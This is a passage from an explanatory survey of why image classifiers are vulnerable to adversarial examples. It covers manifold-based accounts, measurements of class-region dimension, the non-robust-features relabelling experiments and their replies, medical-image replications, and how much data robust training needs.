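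Shallow dimples are enough if the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold, but this steepness also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny perturbation. The model also explains why a perturbation that changes the network's answer from cat to guacamole doesn't look like guacamole. The attack goes straight through the nearby boundary instead of moving along the manifold towards real pictures of guacamole. In an image with n values, a perpendicular direction usually consists of many changes of around 1/√n each, which look like static.

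Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. The boundary quickly moved close to the data and then bent around the points. For a CIFAR-10 network, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the training set, then fluctuated without falling further.

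They also approximated the manifold of real images with an autoencoder and split ordinary perturbations into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. In their examples, the off-manifold part alone was almost enough to change the network's answer, while the on-manifold part barely affected its scores. But only the on-manifold part made sense to a person. When the attack made the network classify an 8 as a 2, this part darkened sections of the loops, and when the attack made it classify a plane as a ship, this part turned the grass blue like the sea.

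An attack restricted entirely to off-manifold directions needed only slightly longer perturbations than an unrestricted attack, while on-manifold attacks needed much longer ones. Some of this difference would arise even if the manifold's directions had nothing to do with the task, because an attacker limited to a few random directions also needs a longer perturbation. But this effect does not explain why the on-manifold changes resemble the target class.

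The evidence from CIFAR-10 is less convincing than the pictures in two and three dimensions. The boundary was already close to the images before training, and the later fall in average distance shows only that it moved closer. A boundary that crossed the manifold in many places could give the same average.

The model's account of adversarial training is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues say that adversarial training deepens the dimples, which moves the boundary further away in off-manifold directions but leaves on-manifold distances about the same. Attacks should then have a larger on-manifold part, which would explain why perturbations made to fool robust networks often resemble the target class. Deeper dimples should also bend more sharply, but in measurements on CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the boundary flatter near test images. Both could be true if the dimples have broad bottoms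 and the sharp bends lie between images.

Salvatore and colleagues object that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues found some on the manifold. This finding rules out the claim that every adversarial example is off the manifold. It is weaker evidence against the claim that most of the fragility comes from leaving the manifold, since on-manifold errors were harder to find and became rarer as test accuracy improved.

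Transfer is a bigger gap in the model, and Shamir and colleagues list it as the main open problem. They hope to explain it by the shape of the manifold, which is the same for all networks trained on the same kind of images. A shared manifold could give different networks boundaries in similar places. But there are thousands of directions off the manifold, and the model does not explain why separately trained networks should be steep in the same ones.

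### How much of the input space belongs to a class?

In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied the regions that networks assign to each class instead of the paths that attacks take. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for class c as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a high probability:

{ x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of input values. To sample this region, they start from random static and follow the gradient of log p(c | x), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. They collected up to a million images in this way for each class.

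They then measured how many directions the samples vary in. The variances along the samples' main directions are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D of their covariance matrix, and the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. If they vary equally in every direction, the ratio is D.

The table compares several networks' results with the ratio for real images of a class. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, so its region contains images that closely match a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

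| Network and images | Input values | Ratio for the region | Ratio for real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, images of CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

Another estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for real CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the standard network's region. On larger images, CLIP's region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

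Other experiments also suggest that these regions extend far beyond real images. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed photographs by up to 80 brightness levels in ways meant to preserve a network's answer. With their best method, that network still gave the original class about 91% of the time, while other networks did so less than 5% of the time.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because the region for each class fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point in the cube. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

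(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each dimension. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, that distance remains in full, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the random point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid's own size covers some or all of that.

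The CIFAR-10 simulation used radii between 6 and 30, chosen so that a full-dimensional ellipsoid would have about the same volume as the estimate for the standard network's region. The squared distance was about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions and 50 for those with all 3,072. Between two random points, it is 512.

They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks generally had regions that had lower participation ratios and were farther from static. The average squared distance ranged from nearly zero for the networks with the highest ratios to about 600 for those with the lowest. Starting from real images instead of static gave slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks in much the same order.

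For most networks the samples looked like static, but for a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some looked like horses, dogs and deer. The ratios for those three classes were only 140, 133 and 80.

### Does high dimension cause short distances?

Dimension and distance are related across the 18 networks, but this doesn't establish which causes the other. The sampling method could produce the same pattern if the causation ran the other way. This objection comes from analysing the method and is not a published result.

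Each sample starts as random static, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is fragile, a tiny change is enough, so the final image is still almost the same static. Static varies equally in every direction, which gives it a very high participation ratio. For N images of static that nobody has altered, the measured ratio would be about

D / (1 + D/N).

With a million images, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for standard networks, so their figures may mostly describe the random noise they started with. Their frequency analysis supports this, as it found that the standard networks' samples were effectively white noise. The short distance would then cause the high ratio.

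The choice of starting images should therefore matter a great deal. If the search for a fragile network's "cat" region started from photographs of dogs, a tiny change to each photograph would make the network classify it as a cat with high confidence, and the samples would still vary in almost the same way as the original photographs. Their ratio would be around 10 instead of 3,060, even though the network and the region would be the same.

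A network's scores change continuously, so the region has some volume, like the supposed pockets of adversarial examples. Strictly speaking, it therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread out.

The short distances in the ellipsoid model depend on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension, so the model does not settle the question either. A region with all 3,072 dimensions can still be far from most images. If every radius is 1, the formula gives a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far as between two random points.

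For a robust network's ratio to fall to 250, its samples must vary mainly along a limited number of shared patterns, which fits with the recognisable animals. Moving the samples a long way is not enough by itself, because adding the same large change to every image of static would leave the ratio at about 3,063. But a network can be fairly robust without its samples varying in this way. One with 43.21% robust accuracy had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs, and its samples were unrecognisable.

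The measurement would be fairer if each sample kept moving at random inside the region until it no longer depended on its starting image. Researchers could test the causal claim by training networks to have a low ratio and checking whether their robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks had been trained this way.

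## Training on mislabelled adversarial images: are the perturbations useful signals?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network only on adversarial images made using another network, with labels that look wrong to a person. The trained network still classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so the perturbations must contain useful information about real images and are not just quirks of the other network's decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks are fragile because they learn patterns that predict the class, including some that a small perturbation can reverse.

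### Useful features and non-robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E means the average over images and their labels. Such a feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image:

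E[ min y · f(x + δ), over all perturbations δ within the limit ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the label by perturbing the image.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) calculated how much an attack can reduce the usefulness of a linear feature. The feature is an image's position along one direction, divided by σ, the standard deviation of images in that direction. A perturbation with an L2 norm of ε can shift this feature by up to ε/σ, which lowers its usefulness by the same amount. If the usefulness is 0.3 and ε is 0.5, the attack lowers it to 0.2 when σ is 5 and to −0.7 when σ is 0.5.

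Predictive patterns are therefore most fragile in directions where images vary little. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are vulnerable in the same kind of direction, but in their examples the tilt came mostly from fitting accidental patterns in the training set. A useful feature, by contrast, also works on new images, so standard training doesn't penalise a network for using it.

### The relabelling experiment

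The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train a standard network on the CIFAR-10 training set.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and run 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network predict that class, with an L2 limit of 0.5.
3. Give the perturbed image the target class as its label. If the attack pushed a photograph of a cat towards "deer", its label is now "deer", although a person still sees a cat.
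4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, then test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In one dataset, they picked targets at random, which made an image's visible content almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". Visible content then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would classify ordinary cats as deer.

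They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, and limited the perturbations to an L2 norm of at most 3. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

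Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. On a separately collected set of CIFAR-style test images, the networks also reached 55% for random targets and 44% for shifted ones.

The shifted-target network was also scored against test labels shifted in the same way, to see how much it relied on visible content. It agreed with the shifted labels 16.2% of the time and with the true labels 43.7% of the time. It had learned mostly from the perturbations, even though it could also have learned from the visible content.

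The result was the opposite when the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network. The new network's predictions then matched the true labels only 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. The small perturbations had barely changed the features that the robust network used, so the new network could learn little from them.

Nakkiran (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. Someone could perturb each training image towards the next class but leave its correct label in place, and nobody inspecting the training set would see anything wrong. By symmetry, the resulting network should give the previous class in the list for 43.7% of unaltered test images, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

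### Fragility as a result of successful generalisation

Accidental details of the training images would not help a network classify new ones. Visible content would not help either when the targets are shifted, because the network would learn to match it with the wrong labels. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from the perturbations, which contain patterns that also identify deer in photographs neither network was trained on. The original network responded to these patterns because they improved its predictions.

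Under this explanation, the attacker exploits a pattern that the network has learned correctly, so more training images of the same kind would reinforce it. The network is mistaken only by a human standard, because people decide an image's true class from features that the perturbation barely changes.

Ilyas and colleagues made this idea precise for a simple task with two classes. The classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier picks the class of an input x from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It gives a coordinate of x a large weight if the gap between the class means in that coordinate is large compared with the coordinate's variance.

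Suppose a classifier has two independent inputs. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first input alone gives an error rate of about 16%, the second alone gives 2.3%, and the two together give 1.3%.

The best classifier gives the second input 40 times as much weight as the first. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.125 is enough to move an average example to this classifier's boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the first input. The second input is a non-robust feature, but ignoring it would make the error rate about 12 times as high.

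For a slightly simplified attack, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training learns the same averages but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ gets smaller as the perturbation limit grows. This increases small variances by a larger proportion, so fragile inputs lose weight. With λ = 10, the two inputs in the example have almost equal weights. An average example is then 0.77 from the boundary, but the error rate is about 14%.

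Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task where robustness requires no loss of accuracy, because a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists. Standard training still finds a fragile boundary, because it uses the fragile feature as well as the robust one.

### Removing the fragile features from the training set

If fragile features in the data cause the problem, standard training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build such a "robustified" training set using an adversarially trained network. Let g(x) be the outputs of that network's last hidden layer for an image x. They started from a different, randomly chosen training image and changed it to minimise

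‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂.

The finished image x′ gets the label of x. The robust network computes nearly the same features for both images, while any other features in x′ come from the random starting image and should not predict the label. A second set, made in the same way with a standard network, serves as a comparison. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on these CIFAR-10 sets.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
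|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced a partly robust network when only the images were changed. Ilyas and colleagues took this as evidence that fragility is a property of the dataset as well as the training method. But adversarial training produced a much more robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference when they repeated the experiment with L∞ attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a limit of 8/255, the network trained on robustified images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

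To find out why so little of the robustness carried over, they used the network trained on robustified images to build another dataset by the same matching method. Its images looked much more like those matched to a standard network than like the robustified ones, which suggests that the network was again relying on fragile features. A dataset determines which patterns predict the label but not how a network detects them, so filtering the images cannot guarantee robustness.

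### Transfer through shared features

Non-robust features could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, without assuming that the networks are linear. If separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data, a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool all of them, including networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the shifted-target images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that then classified unaltered test images more accurately were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled more often when the designs were given standard training instead.

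This is what we would expect if shared features cause transfer, but five network designs are a small sample. Networks that resemble ResNet-50 might both learn more from its perturbations and be fooled by them more easily, whether or not the perturbations are useful features of the data. Stronger evidence came from perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer.

### How much comes from visible features?

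In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper, along with answers from Ilyas and colleagues. One concern was that robust features might leak into the perturbed images. Overall colour, for example, can be a robust feature, because a small perturbation cannot reverse it. When the target labels are random, colour is initially unrelated to the label. But if the attack shifts the colour of every image slightly towards its target class, it creates a weak correlation that a network can learn.

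Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. He trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten features, and tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 23.5% for random targets and 6.81% for shifted ones.

Goh compares the 23.5% accuracy of a linear model using robust features with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The original CIFAR-10 accuracy with random target labels was 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so robust features account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. The share could be higher, because a more complex model might get more out of robust features than a linear one.

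Goh found no leakage for shifted targets, where the accuracy of 6.81% was below chance. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted version to rule out leakage. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, so robust features still indicate the original class, which works against the new network's learning the correct labels. The 43.7% result for shifted targets is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3% result.

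Goh's reply on linear features identifies a flaw in the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. If we mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, the mixture can count as useful and non-robust, even though no fragile pattern in the data predicts the class. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all real images and differs on other inputs.

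Ilyas and colleagues accepted that the definition allows such mixtures, but argued that their experiment rules them out as an explanation. They reasoned that attacking a mixture would change only its useless part. The useful part would stay paired with the wrong label in the shifted-target images, so a network trained on them would fail on ordinary photographs.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

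Nakkiran asked whether every adversarial example depends on useful features. He built an attack that fools one network f but not ten others of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starting weights. For an image with true class y and target class t, the attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks.

The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second keeps the other networks on the true class. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network not used in the attack, and repeated the shifted-target experiment with them. The perturbation limits were 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2, five times the L2 limit in the original experiment.

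| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the images, true labels | Same network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring attack almost always fooled f, but a network trained on its images learned only the misleading visible rule. Nakkiran calls such examples "bugs", meaning faults of a particular network rather than patterns in the data. Ordinary attacks find perturbations with useful content because the gradient tends to point towards patterns in the data, but an attack that avoids those patterns can still succeed.

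In his results for ordinary attacks, the preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found also varied with the kind of attack. With L∞ perturbations, the new network agreed with the shifted labels more often than with the true ones, so it relied more on visible content than on the perturbations.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can resist L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. He trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed the network's prediction on almost every test image.

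The network was still robust after one pass through the training images. It became fragile later, as it bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin described this kind of overfitting, and the result shows that a deep network can become fragile without useful non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and their paper allows for other causes. If attackers can exploit useful features, removing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They also pointed out that when Nakkiran's perturbations stopped transferring between networks, they also stopped being useful for training, as the feature explanation of transfer predicts.

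### Separating the two kinds

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and training method but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities for the original image and for the adversarial one, then measured the distance between the two averages. They divided this distance by the typical distance between unaltered images from the two classes involved.

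A value near 1 means the original and perturbed images differ about as much, for the other networks, as two ordinary images from those classes. A value near 0 means the perturbation has almost no effect on networks other than the one attacked. The table gives results for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and its last column includes only successful attacks.

| L∞ limit | Accuracy under attack | Attacks with a value below 0.1 |
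|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that very small attacks often find bugs, while larger ones mostly change useful features. At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, hardly any adversarial examples looked like bugs. Adversarially trained networks followed the same pattern at larger limits. At 5/255, 42.8% of successful attacks were below 0.1, compared with 3.5% at 32/255.

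They also repeated the relabelling experiments. Ordinary perturbations gave accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for shifted ones. Perturbations made with Nakkiran's method gave only 11.3% and 7.8%, so the new network again learned almost nothing from the examples that did not transfer.

They also flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images slightly, as they had during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time, but non-transferring ones did so only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the true class. Bugs seem to depend on an exact arrangement of pixel changes, whereas useful patterns survive these transformations, as real objects do.

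A training method called sharpness-aware minimisation affected bugs much more than features. It looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of successful attacks with values below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to change the useful features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

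The measure probably overstates how sharply attacks switch from bugs to features. In the 2013 experiments, many perturbations fooled a second network only after Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them. Some examples that look like bugs at 1/255 may likewise be weak versions of those that look like features at 8/255.

The measure could also count shared faults as features. The four comparison networks have the same design and training method as the one under attack, so a weakness caused by either could appear in all five without reflecting a useful pattern in the data. The relabelling experiment checks for this, because perturbations that exploited only such a weakness would not teach a new network to classify real images.

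### Other training methods

If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, other ways of training a network might use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), using three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

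They used images matched to the hidden features of either a robust or a standard network, as in the robustified-dataset experiment, rather than the relabelled adversarial examples. They trained a network on each set with each method, fitted a linear classifier to the network's features, and tested it on ordinary images. They then divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural training images.

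On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across ordinary supervised training and the three other methods was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Li and colleagues report that Ilyas and colleagues, using supervised training alone, had found accuracies of 85.4% and 82.3% for their versions of the two sets. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised training and not truly useful.

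The test is likely to give poor results for non-robust features even if they do predict the class. Each image starts as a random photograph, and matching it to a standard network changes its visible content very little. A method that learns without labels will mostly learn that visible content, which is unrelated to the assigned class. Contrastive training also crops images and alters their colours, which may hide the faint patterns that make up non-robust features.

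The transfer results from Li and colleagues are a more serious problem for the original explanation. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained with different methods, even when the design was the same. Shared data is therefore not enough to explain transfer, since the training method also affects which patterns a network uses. These results do not contradict the claim that the patterns help supervised networks generalise.

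The patterns may not always be useful even when training uses labels. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports training three small networks to distinguish drones from everything else, then building relabelled datasets from their adversarial examples. With strong attacks, networks of two designs learned the new labels almost perfectly and predicted them on new perturbed images, but a network of the third design did no better than chance. The attacks changed pixel values by up to a quarter or half of the full range, so this is only weak evidence about imperceptible perturbations.

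### What the perturbations contain

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that learning from perturbations works in a simple case. They considered a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained indefinitely on N images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. An earlier theorem shows that such a network makes the same decisions as the linear function

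F(z) = λ₁y₁⟨x₁, z⟩ + … + λ_N y_N⟨x_N, z⟩.

Here each xₙ is a training image, yₙ is its label (+1 or −1), λₙ is a positive weight, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching pixel values, which measures how similar xₙ is to a new image z. The gradient of F is a weighted sum of all the training images, added for one class and subtracted for the other. The best perturbation is this sum scaled to the allowed length, though it may look like static.

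The score of a new network trained on the perturbed and relabelled images is the sum of two terms. One comes from the visible images with their new labels, and the other comes from the perturbations and equals F(z) multiplied by a positive constant. If the new labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a typical new image, the first term is then at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values and N is the number of training images, while the second is of order d/√N. With 10,000 training images, the perturbation term is therefore roughly 100 times as large, ignoring constant factors.

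The new network can classify real images because it recovers the original network's rule. If the original network had learned a rule that failed on new images, the new one would learn that rule too.

Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random static. On an artificial task with 10,000 input values, a network trained on 10,000 such images classified the original data with 99% accuracy, against about 50% when the static had no perturbations. Training on perturbed static worked less well for real images, giving 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

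The theorem's assumptions are far from realistic. If all N training images have the same length, the similarity ⟨xₙ, xₖ⟩ between any two must be less than about 1/(3N) of an image's squared length. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that limit is 1/150,000, and real photographs are much more similar than that.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed this condition and allowed any data and any perturbation size, but assumed a network so wide that its weights barely change during training. The required width grows with the square of the input dimension, which is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 before other factors are included. In their experiments on artificial data, about 100 neurons were enough. They again found that each perturbation is close to a weighted sum of training images, and that the old and new networks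 agree on inputs far enough from the boundary.

These proofs support the claim that perturbations contain information about the classes, but they do not show that this information consists of non-robust features. The first paper's result for perturbed images also assumes random targets, and robust features can leak in that version of the experiment.

The division between robust and non-robust features may be too sharp. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that both kinds rely on the same underlying patterns, and *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features a person can recognise. The second paper offers this as a partial explanation for transfer and the relabelling result. If these accounts are right, a perturbation towards "deer" may contain faint traces of a deer's shape instead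 of a separate set of invisible cues, and a network trained on it would still learn something true about deer.

### Medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical image datasets, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. The researchers chose target classes at random and limited each perturbation to 4/255 in L∞ norm. They measured balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally however many images it has.

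A network trained only on the relabelled images classified nine types of tissue with 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for standard training. On X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia, accuracy was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was also well above chance on the other three datasets, so the original finding is not limited to photographs of animals and vehicles.

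Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 88.55% to 76.08% for tissue and from 82.90% to 72.60% for retinal scans. Mouton and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of non-robust features. But adversarial training also affects a network in other ways, so the drop doesn't directly measure how useful those features are.

The order reversed on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other defects. The standard network's accuracy was 24.89% for tissue and 27.72% for retinal scans, while the adversarially trained network reached 45.78% and 60.90%. A pattern can therefore generalise well to new images from the same source and still fail when the images change in ways no attacker chose.

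Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so robust features could account for some of the accuracy after relabelling, as they did on CIFAR-10. Repeating the experiment with shifted targets would test more strictly whether the fragile patterns in medical images are useful on their own.

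## How much data and how large a network robustness needs

If standard training learns fragile patterns because they predict the label, more images of the same kind will only reinforce them. More images can still help a network trained for robustness, though it may need a great many. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust accuracy can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy, even on a simple two-class task.

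### One example or many

Every input in their task is a list of d numbers. The average input is θ in class +1 and −θ in class −1, where θ has length √d, so its entries are typically around 1 in size. Each example is its class average plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. A learner has to produce a classifier from n labelled examples.

If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With high probability, this classifier has an error rate of at most 1%. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so its effects on the score largely cancel, while the effects of θ add up.

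The noise in the weights does more harm under attack, because a perturbation with an L∞ norm of ε can shift a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise makes that sum larger. Averaging several examples reduces the noise. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, averaging an unspecified constant times ε²√d examples brings the robust error down to 1%.

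Their main theorem shows that no other method can do much better. It assumes that θ is itself random, with normally distributed entries, and that σ is a constant times d^(1/4). Any learning method then has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) if

n ≤ c ε²√d / log d,

where c is another unspecified constant. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of ½, so with this few examples no method does noticeably better. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as √d, while ordinary accuracy still needs only one.

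The proof relies on the learner's limited knowledge of θ. Let z be the best estimate of θ after n examples. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs from class +1 are centred on z and those from class −1 on −z, with the same spread. An attacker who subtracts z from inputs in class +1 and adds it to inputs in class −1 gives both classes the same distribution, so any classifier can only guess. The attack stays within the limit if no entry of z is larger than ε. With few examples this is very likely, because the best estimate of each entry is then close to zero. The same z works against every learning method, so in this task adversarial examples transfer between all classifiers trained on the same data.

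For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. The constants in the theorem are unknown, but we can calculate the errors of the averaging classifier directly. Suppose each entry of θ is +1 or −1 and σ is 4.5.

| Training examples | Typical error, no attack | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 41% | 99% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 47% |
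| 12 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.6% |

With one training example, the classifier is almost always right on unaltered inputs and almost always wrong under the larger attack. A dozen examples are enough to make it robust to that attack. If we quadruple d and let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), the numbers of examples needed roughly double.

The limit that applies to every method is looser. With the same σ, the exact formula behind the theorem sets almost no limit at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1, any method given one training example has an expected robust error of at least 49%, whereas a linear classifier with the true θ as its weights would have a robust error of about 0.6%.

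### Tests on real images

Robustness does not always require more data than ordinary accuracy, even in high dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, each matching the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both ordinary accuracy and robustness.

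Thresholding also helped on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white. Networks with a fixed thresholding layer reached good robust accuracy with far fewer training images. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values cover the whole range.

Schmidt and colleagues measured the need for data by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. The networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without one. On SVHN, accuracy without an attack stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

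Their clearest evidence of a generalisation problem came from adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The network learned to classify nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of test images correctly when they were unaltered, so most of its errors under attack were on images it could otherwise classify. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy was small.

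Standard networks fail differently, because they are about as fragile on their training images as on new ones. Standard training does not optimise for robustness even on the images it uses, and more data does not change that, as Kindermans and Staats found with their 66 million images of curves. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem explains why a network may be less robust on new images than on its training images, so it does not explain the fragility of standard networks, which are not robust on either.

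### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that, during adversarial training, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images while it fell on the test images. They call this robust overfitting.

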